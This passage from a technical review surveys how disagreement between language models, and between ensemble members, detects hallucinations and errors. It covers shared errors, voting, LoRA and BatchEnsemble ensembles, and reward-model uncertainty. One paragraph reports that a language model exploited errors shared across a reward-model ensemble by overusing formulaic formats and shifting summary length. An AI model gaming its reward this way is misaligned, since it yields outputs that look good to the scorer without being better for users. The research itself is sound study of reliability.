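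They examined the problem with two measurements for each dataset. The first was the overlap between the questions each model answered correctly. If two models each answer 60 questions correctly and 50 of these are the same, at least one model is right on 70 questions, so the overlap is 50 out of 70, or 71%. The second was how much accuracy would rise above that of the best model if someone could always pick a model that was right. Across datasets, the AUROC of the gap correlated at +0.72 with the overlap and −0.72 with the possible rise in accuracy. The gap therefore works best when the models answer the same questions correctly and make different mistakes. If they answer different questions correctly, one model's right answer will often conflict with the wrong answers of the others.

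Comparing a model with weaker ones can cause false alarms, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. This model was the most accurate of the five, at 69%, while the others ranged from 35% to 61%. Its gap had an AUROC of 0.35, which means the model tended to differ more from the others when it was right. Its spread alone had an AUROC of 0.73, and including the other models lowered this to 0.63. A user with access to several models will usually take answers from the best one, where the risk of such false alarms is greatest.

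### Disagreement or knowledge

A second model might expose an error merely by answering differently, or it might do so because it knows the right answer. To see how these contribute, suppose a detector flags an answer whenever a checking model gives a different one. Let d be the share of the reference model's wrong answers from which the checking model differs, and let k be the share of right answers with which it agrees. The detector ranks a wrong answer above a right one if the checking model differs from the wrong one and agrees with the right one, which happens with probability dk. If it differs from both or agrees with both, they tie and count as half. Adding these cases gives

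AUROC = (d + k)/2

A checking model that answers with random names from a phone book disagrees with nearly every wrong answer, so d is close to 1. But it also disagrees with nearly every right answer, so k is close to 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. With d = 0.9 and k = 0.7, the AUROC is 0.8. A checking model can catch errors just by disagreeing, but it needs knowledge to confirm right answers and avoid false alarms. More knowledge can also raise d if the checking model has learned the truth where the reference model has learned a misconception.

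Hamidieh and colleagues tested the effect of size by comparing Mistral 7B with one other model at a time on TriviaQA. A checking model less than half Mistral's size improved on Mistral's own spread, and larger, more capable models improved on it further. In another test, they used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights to check models of various sizes, including one with 32 billion. The total again did better than the spread, although both became less accurate as the reference model grew. A checking model therefore doesn't have to know more than the model it checks, though knowing more helps. Using a checking model from another family also seems to help, since noisy copies of the reference model gave smaller gains.

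Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Llama is five times as large and could presumably answer many of the questions correctly, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference comes from Llama being more accurate. It also leaves out cases in which Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer on some samples but not all, so a single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error somewhat more often.

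They used this difference between models to build a cross-model probe:

1. The reference model answers the question.
2. A checking model reads the question and the answer, and the program saves one of its hidden states.
3. A small neural network, trained on answers labeled right or wrong, uses that hidden state to score how likely the answer is to be wrong.
4. The program combines this score, v, with the score m from a similar probe on the reference model's own hidden states. The result is (1 − λ)m + λv, where the weight λ is the one that works best on held-out questions.

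On repeated errors, the cross-model probe raised the AUROC over the reference model's own probe by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different datasets. The checking model was larger than the reference model in all of these tests. Tan and colleagues then kept Qwen2.5 7B as the reference model and varied the checking model, using the repeated errors Qwen2.5 7B made on science questions. Qwen2.5 7B's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on these errors.

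| Checking model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on the checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The 3-billion-parameter models added only 0.01 to 0.02, while the two large models added 0.04 to 0.05. The best weight for Qwen2.5 72B was 1, so the reference model's own hidden states contributed nothing. Most of the gain from a large checking model seems to come from its knowledge. There is also slight evidence that independence matters. The two 3-billion-parameter models did equally well alone, but the Llama model improved the combined result more than the Qwen model, which came from the same family as the reference.

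Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, argue that difference matters more than capability on some tasks. In their method, the checking model reads an answer but doesn't write one. Its surprise is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability it gives to token t of the answer and T is the number of tokens. If the checking model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the reference model's own predictions. Having the checking model write its own answer and comparing the two worked better still, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation.

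On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.11) between the AUROC and the difference in accuracy between the two models. They conclude that the checking model doesn't need to be more capable on tasks of this kind. But they tested only 15 pairs, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In their most striking example with two models of the same size, Qwen2.5 7B checked OLMo 7B with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy, but Qwen was also more accurate on these questions (72% versus 56%).

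Gorbett and Jana also found that a stronger checking model helps on trivia questions. For answers from a Llama model with 1 billion weights, Llama 3 8B's surprise had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the less accurate Qwen2.5 7B. The small model's own perplexity scored 0.85, so a poorly chosen checking model can detect errors less well than the small model's own perplexity does.

### Errors that different models share

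Different companies train their models on much of the same web text and use similar methods, so agreement between models may also reflect a shared mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. Stanford University's leaderboard, HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one hosted by the company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

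Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% at random.

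Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues' statistical model, fitted to HELM, estimates that two models from different companies agree on about 52% of the questions both get wrong if each is one standard deviation less accurate than average, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. This matters for anyone checking a strong model with other strong models.

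Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

Mistakes in the answer keys explain some of the overlap. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) studied 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. Every pair of models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models agreed on an answer marked wrong, but six of those questions had a faulty key or more than one right option. As models improve, faulty questions should make up a larger share of their remaining errors, which may be one reason accurate models appear to share more errors. But faulty questions cannot explain most of the overlap,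 since Bradley notes that the key is right for most questions.

Recent models show similar overlap. Ding compared GPT-4.1's most common answer to each of 46 GPQA questions with those of three Claude models. To allow for a preference for certain option letters, Ding calculated the expected overlap by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions.

| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected from letter preferences |
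|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The overlap was about twice the expected level in each case, though with only 12 questions the result for Opus could be due to chance. Sample agreement on the shared errors was typically high for both companies' models, so sampling would usually miss these errors. All four models got the same six questions wrong, including one on which they unanimously rejected the official answer, which may be another faulty key.

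*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem when models judge other models' responses. Three frontier models from different companies judged 91% to 93% of cases correctly, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose that two judges each err in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in

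0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%

of cases. Independent judges would expose 92% of each other's errors, but these would expose only about 40%. Judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company.

Shared errors also appear to limit voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that better models or access to legal sources would improve reliability, but consensus would not.

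### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how often models share errors range from 9.6% to 87%, but they are shares of different things.

| Study | Format | Cases counted | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Free text | All questions on which one model repeated an error | 9.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Mostly ten options | Questions that both models got wrong | 42% |
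| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Four options | Questions that both models got wrong | 60% |
| Ding | Four options | Questions that both models got wrong | 50–71% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Four options | Questions that at least one of 15 models got wrong | 87% |

The chance that a checking model repeats the reference model's error is

P(same error) = P(checking model wrong) × P(same answer if both wrong)

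where both probabilities apply only to questions that the reference model got wrong. Kim and colleagues measured the last factor. If the checking model is also wrong on half of the reference model's errors and then matches it 60% of the time, it repeats 30% of the errors and exposes the other 70%. Tan and colleagues measured something closer to the whole product, and their larger checking model would have been wrong less often.

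GPT-4.1 got about half of the GPQA questions wrong in the rest of Ding's study. If that also holds for these 46 questions, it made about 23 errors, of which Opus repeated 6 and the two smaller Claude models repeated 10 each. Comparing GPT-4.1 with one of these models would then have exposed between 57% and 74% of its errors. That is much lower than the 90% estimated from Tan and colleagues' figure, but much higher than one might expect from the overlap of 50% to 71%.

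The 87% for Colombian law appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. That share is always 100% if only one model fails. If two models fail and choose at random among three wrong options, it averages 67%. The figure must therefore be higher than the overlap between pairs that Kim and colleagues report.

The format matters because a multiple-choice question offers every model the same few wrong answers, and the test's writers chose many of them to be tempting. A model that answers in its own words can be wrong in far more ways. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer:

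| Question set | Form of the answer | All four gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | Whole number up to 999 | 0% |
| MATH-500 | Free-form | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | Number | 1.4% |
| OlympiadBench | Free-form | 4.0% |
| GPQA | Four options | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Up to ten options | 14.3% |

Liu attributes the high figure for MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. But GPQA has only four options and a much lower figure, so the content of the questions must matter as well. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, although Ding measured 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members. Liu's test settings may have lowered the scores, so the multiple-choice results warrant caution.

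Liu also derives a formula for this shared-error rate. If p is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, and s is the chance that a wrong model falls for the most popular error, the rate for M models is

sᴹ × average of (1 − p)ᴹ

where the average runs over all questions. Consider three models that are right 70% of the time, with s = 0.5. If every question is equally hard, all three give the same wrong answer on 0.5³ × 0.3³, or 0.3%, of the questions. If some questions are much harder than others, so that the models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the rate in Liu's model rises to 1.2%. Adding models lowers the rate as long as s is below 1, but a misconception that nearly every model has learned keeps s close to 1 on some questions, and extra models then help very little.

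This problem remains when models answer in free text. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, using other models helped least on TruthfulQA, where it raised the average AUROC by only 0.02. They attribute this to the variety of valid answers to its questions. The questions also target misconceptions, which would have the same effect if the models shared them.

Finally, finding the right answer by vote is harder than detecting a wrong one. Suppose five models answer A, A, A, B and C, and the right answer is B. The vote returns A, but the disagreement still gives the user a reason to doubt it. A low score for voting therefore doesn't show that disagreement is a poor way to detect errors.

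Whether voting helps also depends on the alternative. In the Colombian study, the vote was less accurate than the four best models but more accurate than the other 11, which pulled it down. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors were independent, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors made the vote much less accurate. Still, the vote was 10 percentage points more accurate than a typical model, and a user without an answer key may not know which model is best. Liu found that voting across models worked better than voting among one model's samples. On OlympiadBench, the cross-model vote chose the right answer from a fixed set of candidates on 72.6% of problems, compared with 65.4% for the single-model vote. On GPQA the difference was only 2.6 points and could be due to chance.

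However, Liu found that agreement among one model's samples can be better calibrated than agreement across models, even when the cross-model vote is right more often.

The Colombian results include some evidence about detection. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. At least 95% of their unanimous answers were therefore right, even if they all chose the same wrong option on each of those 5, compared with 90.5% of the best model's answers overall. Accepting only unanimous answers would leave about two thirds of the questions for someone to check.

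## Whether variety can be had without training several models

Other developers' models can expose errors that a model repeats, but a suitable one isn't always available. For example, a hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its own records has no second model with the same training. Researchers have looked for ways to make varied copies of a model using fewer resources. Copies that have more in common need fewer resources but are more likely to repeat one another's mistakes.

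### Why separate training runs give different networks

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, asked why networks that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples make such good ensembles. They describe the loss as a landscape, where each location is a possible setting of the weights and its height is the network's loss at that setting. Training moves the weights downhill until they reach a low point. Fort and colleagues suspected that separate runs end at different low points, while methods such as dropout only explore the area around one.

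Two networks can be far apart on this map and still compute the same function, so Fort and colleagues compared predictions as well as weights. For each pair of networks, they measured the share of test images that the two labeled differently. A less accurate network has more room to differ, so they divided this share by the error rate of the network they were comparing with the original. They also used t-SNE, which draws similar sets of predictions close together on a flat plot.

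Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions, but networks with different starting weights did not, even when they were equally accurate. Fort and colleagues then made altered copies of a trained network by applying dropout, moving the weights in random directions, and drawing new weights from two distributions based on the last steps of training. On the t-SNE plots, all these copies stayed near the original network.

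A calculation in the paper shows why small random changes are a poor source of variety. Suppose a network sorts images into ten categories with 90% accuracy, and a copy changes a random 11% of its labels. The copy's accuracy drops to about 80%, because most of the changed labels were right. Two networks with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would disagree on about 19% of images without losing accuracy. Real networks from separate runs disagreed less than that, but still had a better trade-off between accuracy and disagreement than the copies did.

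The gap was wider on unfamiliar images. When networks trained on objects and animals were given photographs of house numbers, the divergence between five separately trained networks was 0.384. It was 0.155 for copies moved in random directions, 0.153 for snapshots from one run, and 0.087 and 0.034 for the two kinds of newly drawn weights.

*Deep Ensembles* also tests starting weights and example order separately. Varying either one made networks differ, but starting weights had the larger effect. This is a problem for language models, because copies fine-tuned from one base model start from nearly identical weights. However, the evidence comes from image classifiers. Disagreement also helps to detect errors only if it is greater on wrong answers than on right ones.

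### Copies fine-tuned from one base model

Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training, so an obvious compromise is to pre-train one model and fine-tune several copies of it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried this with reward models, which developers use in post-training to score texts by how much people are likely to prefer them. They gave each copy a new, random final layer, then fine-tuned all its weights on a different random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries.

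The ensemble was first used to choose which comparisons to train on. From each set of 16 random candidates, the program picked the one on which the ensemble's members differed most, until it had 4,096 comparisons. Models trained on these were no more accurate than models trained on random comparisons.

To see whether poor uncertainty estimates were the cause, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then measured the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak, at 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42.

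The ensemble's averaged probabilities were well calibrated, so the weakness was specific to the disagreement. Gleave and Irving suspected that copies of one base model are too alike, because each copy has to stay close to the base model to benefit from its pre-training, and copies that stay close to it cannot differ much from one another. Their experiment could not confirm this because it had no separately pre-trained models for comparison. The correlation of 0.36 is also no lower than Xiao and Wang found between disagreement and hallucination in separately trained captioning models, although the two papers measured error differently.

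Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *Helping or Herding?*. They pre-trained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, with different seeds, to produce 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were to judge summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness of an assistant's replies, and whether news summaries were consistent with their sources.

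Comparing the scores of different reward models requires some care. A reward model trained on preferences gives the probability that people prefer text y₂ to text y₁ as

σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so two models can agree on every preference but give very different scores. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty during training that kept the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

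On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed more when used to choose among a language model's outputs. When one reward model selected the output it scored highest, reward models that shared its pre-training run gave that output higher scores than those from other runs did. With 16 outputs to choose from, two reward models from different pre-training runs scored different outputs highest more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and assistant replies.

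This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion, since copies of one base model tend to overrate the same outputs. It also shows that a new pre-training seed produces useful variety even if the design and text source stay the same. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to guide a language model, separately pre-trained members gave better results than copies of one base model, and both did better than a single reward model.

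Still, even separately pre-trained members shared some errors, which the language model learned to exploit. For example, assistants overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries became too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for quality. The members probably shared these errors partly because they had all learned from the same human judgments. The test is also harder than ordinary error detection, because training a language model for high reward in effect searches for outputs that every member overrates.

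*RewardUQ* (2026), a more recent comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, found that model size and initialization affected performance most. It also concluded that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, so the weak results of one fine-tuned ensemble may not apply to all fine-tuned ensembles.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles*, studied tasks closer to hallucination detection: synthetic strings, arithmetic and question answering, with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. Ensemble disagreement predicted uncertainty better than the likelihood a single model assigned to its output. This leaves open whether fine-tuned copies do better than repeated samples from one model.

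### Small additions to a shared model

Each fully fine-tuned copy needs its own set of weights. For a version of Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion weights, each set takes 25 gigabytes, so an ensemble of five takes 125 gigabytes. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) note in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that this requirement limited earlier experiments to models with about 1.5 billion weights.

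Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so it has far fewer numbers to train and store than the matrix it changes.

In symbols, the new weight matrix is

W + αBA

where W is the original matrix, A and B are the narrow ones, and α is a constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the correction needs only 64,000, or 0.4% as many.

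A LoRA ensemble trains several of these corrections, called adapters, for one shared model. B starts at zero, so every member initially behaves exactly like the base model. A starts with different random values in each member, so the members diverge during training. An adapter for the LLaMA model takes up 30 megabytes and loads in 0.1 seconds, while the whole model takes about 6 seconds to load. Storage is therefore no longer an obstacle, but each member still has to process the question separately.

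Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph tested ensembles of five adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Before fine-tuning, the model was well calibrated but often wrong. Fine-tuning a single adapter made it more accurate but overconfident in its mistakes. The ensemble was usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter, and it did better than test-time dropout or an ensemble that varied only the final layer.

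They also tried a strong penalty on the size of B, which keeps every member close to the base model and so should make the members more alike. The penalty usually improved calibration but often reduced accuracy. Ensembling still helped. As in Gleave and Irving's study, averaging similar copies can give good probabilities. These results don't show how well disagreement between the copies identifies wrong answers.

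Arteaga and colleagues tested LoRA ensembles on hallucination detection, along with a memory-saving alternative called BatchEnsemble. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix, and each member has its own factor for every row and every column. A member's weight at any position is the shared weight multiplied by that member's factors for the row and column. For the matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, each member adds only 8,000 numbers. The factors start at random values around 1, so that the members differ without losing what the base model has learned. A LoRA correction then adapts the shared matrix to the task.

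Each ensemble had four members, and the sampling baseline drew four outputs from one model at temperature 0.5. All used the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each method, a simple classifier learned from labeled examples to predict hallucination from the uncertainty estimates. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. The last column shows the models' own accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. In the sampling row, that figure is for a single fine-tuned model.

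| Method | Detection on unanswerable questions | Detection on multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 97.8% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| BatchEnsemble, noise added in training | 96.5% | 66.9% | 53.2% |
| LoRA ensemble | 92.5% | 73.9% | 44.6% |
| Four samples from one model | 92.1% | 69.6% | 56.3% |

The 97.8% result doesn't show that BatchEnsemble can tell a faithful answer from an unfaithful one. Every question in that test lacked an answer in the accompanying text, and any response except "I don't know" counted as a hallucination. A program that only checked for those words would have been right every time.

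The multiple-choice test is more relevant to factual errors. It used 1,000 test answers per method, so each detection score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. BatchEnsemble and sampling scored too close together to rank. The LoRA ensemble did better at detection, but its answers were 12 percentage points less accurate than the single model's. Each method was therefore tested on different errors, and a weaker model's mistakes may be easier to spot.

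Arteaga and colleagues attribute the LoRA ensemble's low accuracy to a strong penalty on the adapters combined with fine-tuning in every part of the network. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph adapted fewer parts and found that ensembling usually improved accuracy, so the low accuracy is probably not inherent in LoRA ensembles. Adding noise during training to make BatchEnsemble's members more varied did not improve detection. Arteaga and colleagues conclude that current methods of measuring epistemic uncertainty do not produce enough diversity.

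BatchEnsemble is faster than drawing one sample per member because it computes all its members' predictions together, and this advantage grows with the number of members. On this evidence, it can replace several samples to save time, but it doesn't detect factual errors better.

### Perturbing one trained model

Other methods need no extra training. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model, while the model generates an answer. Hamidieh and colleagues describe the aim as approximating uncertainty about the weights. The method requires access to the model's internals.

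Hamidieh and colleagues tried a related method, adding noise to the weights themselves. To vary the model's answers while preserving most of its abilities, they split each weight matrix into components, kept the strongest ones unchanged and added noise to the rest. They then used the noisy copies in place of other developers' models in their comparison.

If the noise is too weak, the copies answer exactly as the reference model does. The gap is then 0 and the total equals the spread, so the noisy copies add nothing to ordinary sampling.

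The noisy copies sometimes improved on the spread alone, but they helped less overall than models from other developers. This fits the finding by Fort and colleagues that copies near one solution make similar predictions. Noise may expose an answer that depends on small details of the weights, but a widespread misconception could remain in the components that the noise leaves unchanged. Noisy copies also save less money when comparable open-weight models exist, because those models' developers have already paid for the training.

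Variety can also come from changing the request instead of the model. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the wording of the prompt or the sampling temperature. Generating one answer to each of ten wordings takes about as much computation as generating ten answers to one wording, plus the work of producing the variants. Someone who can only send text to a closed model can still use this method.

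Rewording a question can reveal errors that ordinary sampling misses. Ding's shuffled multiple-choice options, for example, exposed answers that depended on an option's position. But rewording can also make a model change a right answer, so it risks false alarms. A model that has learned a false fact may also repeat it whatever the wording.

There is also some evidence that changing the prompt is not a general substitute for sampling. In the self-consistency experiments with LaMDA, voting over different orderings of the prompt's examples improved accuracy much less than voting over samples did. However, those experiments measured accuracy rather than error detection, and reordering examples changes the prompt less than rewording the question would.

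### Whether disagreement shrinks as models grow

Disagreement even between separately trained models might become less useful as the models get larger. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement can collapse in large models because each one may already act as an ensemble of smaller networks, and averaging over many networks makes the large models more alike.

Imagine a population of small networks in which half give answer A a probability of 99% and the other half give it 1%. Four of these networks, evenly split, have 0.92 bits of disagreement, as in the earlier example of a confident conflict. If each ensemble member were instead a large model equivalent to the average of 100 such networks, nearly every member would give A a probability between 40% and 60%, and the disagreement would fall below 0.01 bits. Total entropy would remain close to 1 bit, but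 almost all of it would be uncertainty within each member.

In this example, the models have not become more certain, and samples from any one of them would split about evenly between the two answers. If large models behave this way, sampling one model could recover much of what an ensemble of small networks would reveal. This agrees with the argument by Abe and colleagues that a larger network can provide the benefits of an ensemble. But post-training could still concentrate the model's probability on one answer and hide that uncertainty.

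Several results above suggest that making models larger does not quickly eliminate the benefit of training them separately. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the difference between reward models from the same pre-training run and those from different runs persisted up to 3 billion weights. In Gleave and Irving's tests, the correlation between disagreement and error rose modestly with model size, up to 1.3 billion weights. For image classifiers, Fort and colleagues found that the advantage of separate runs over nearby copies became clearer with more powerful networks. All these networks are much smaller than current frontier models, so the results don't rule out the benefit collapsing at larger sizes.

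The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much their members share, starting with the least. It gives each method's resource requirements relative to using one existing model. Every method also has to run the model more than once or compute several predictions together.

| Method | What varies | Extra cost | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pre-training with new seeds | Starting weights and sample of training text | One pre-training run and full set of weights per member | Better reward estimates than copies of one base model, but some shared errors |
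| Full fine-tuning of one base model | Final layer, examples or their order | One fine-tuning run and full set of weights per member | Correlation of at most 0.36 between disagreement and error in reward models; better than one model's likelihood in other tasks |
| LoRA ensemble | Small corrections to the weights | One short training run per member; 30 megabytes each for a 13-billion-parameter model | 73.9% detection accuracy on multiple-choice answers, compared with 69.6% for sampling, but from a less accurate model |
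| BatchEnsemble | Row and column factors | One joint training run; very little storage | 68.0% on the same test, too close to sampling to rank |
| Noisy copies | Random changes to the weights | No training, but access to the weights | Sometimes better than sampling alone; smaller gains than with other developers' models |
| Test-time dropout | Which units are switched off | No training if the model already uses dropout, but access to its internals | Predicted translation quality about as well as four separate models in one small test |
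| Changed prompts | Wording, order or temperature | Producing the variants | Reordering options exposed position bias; reordering examples improved accuracy less than sampling did |
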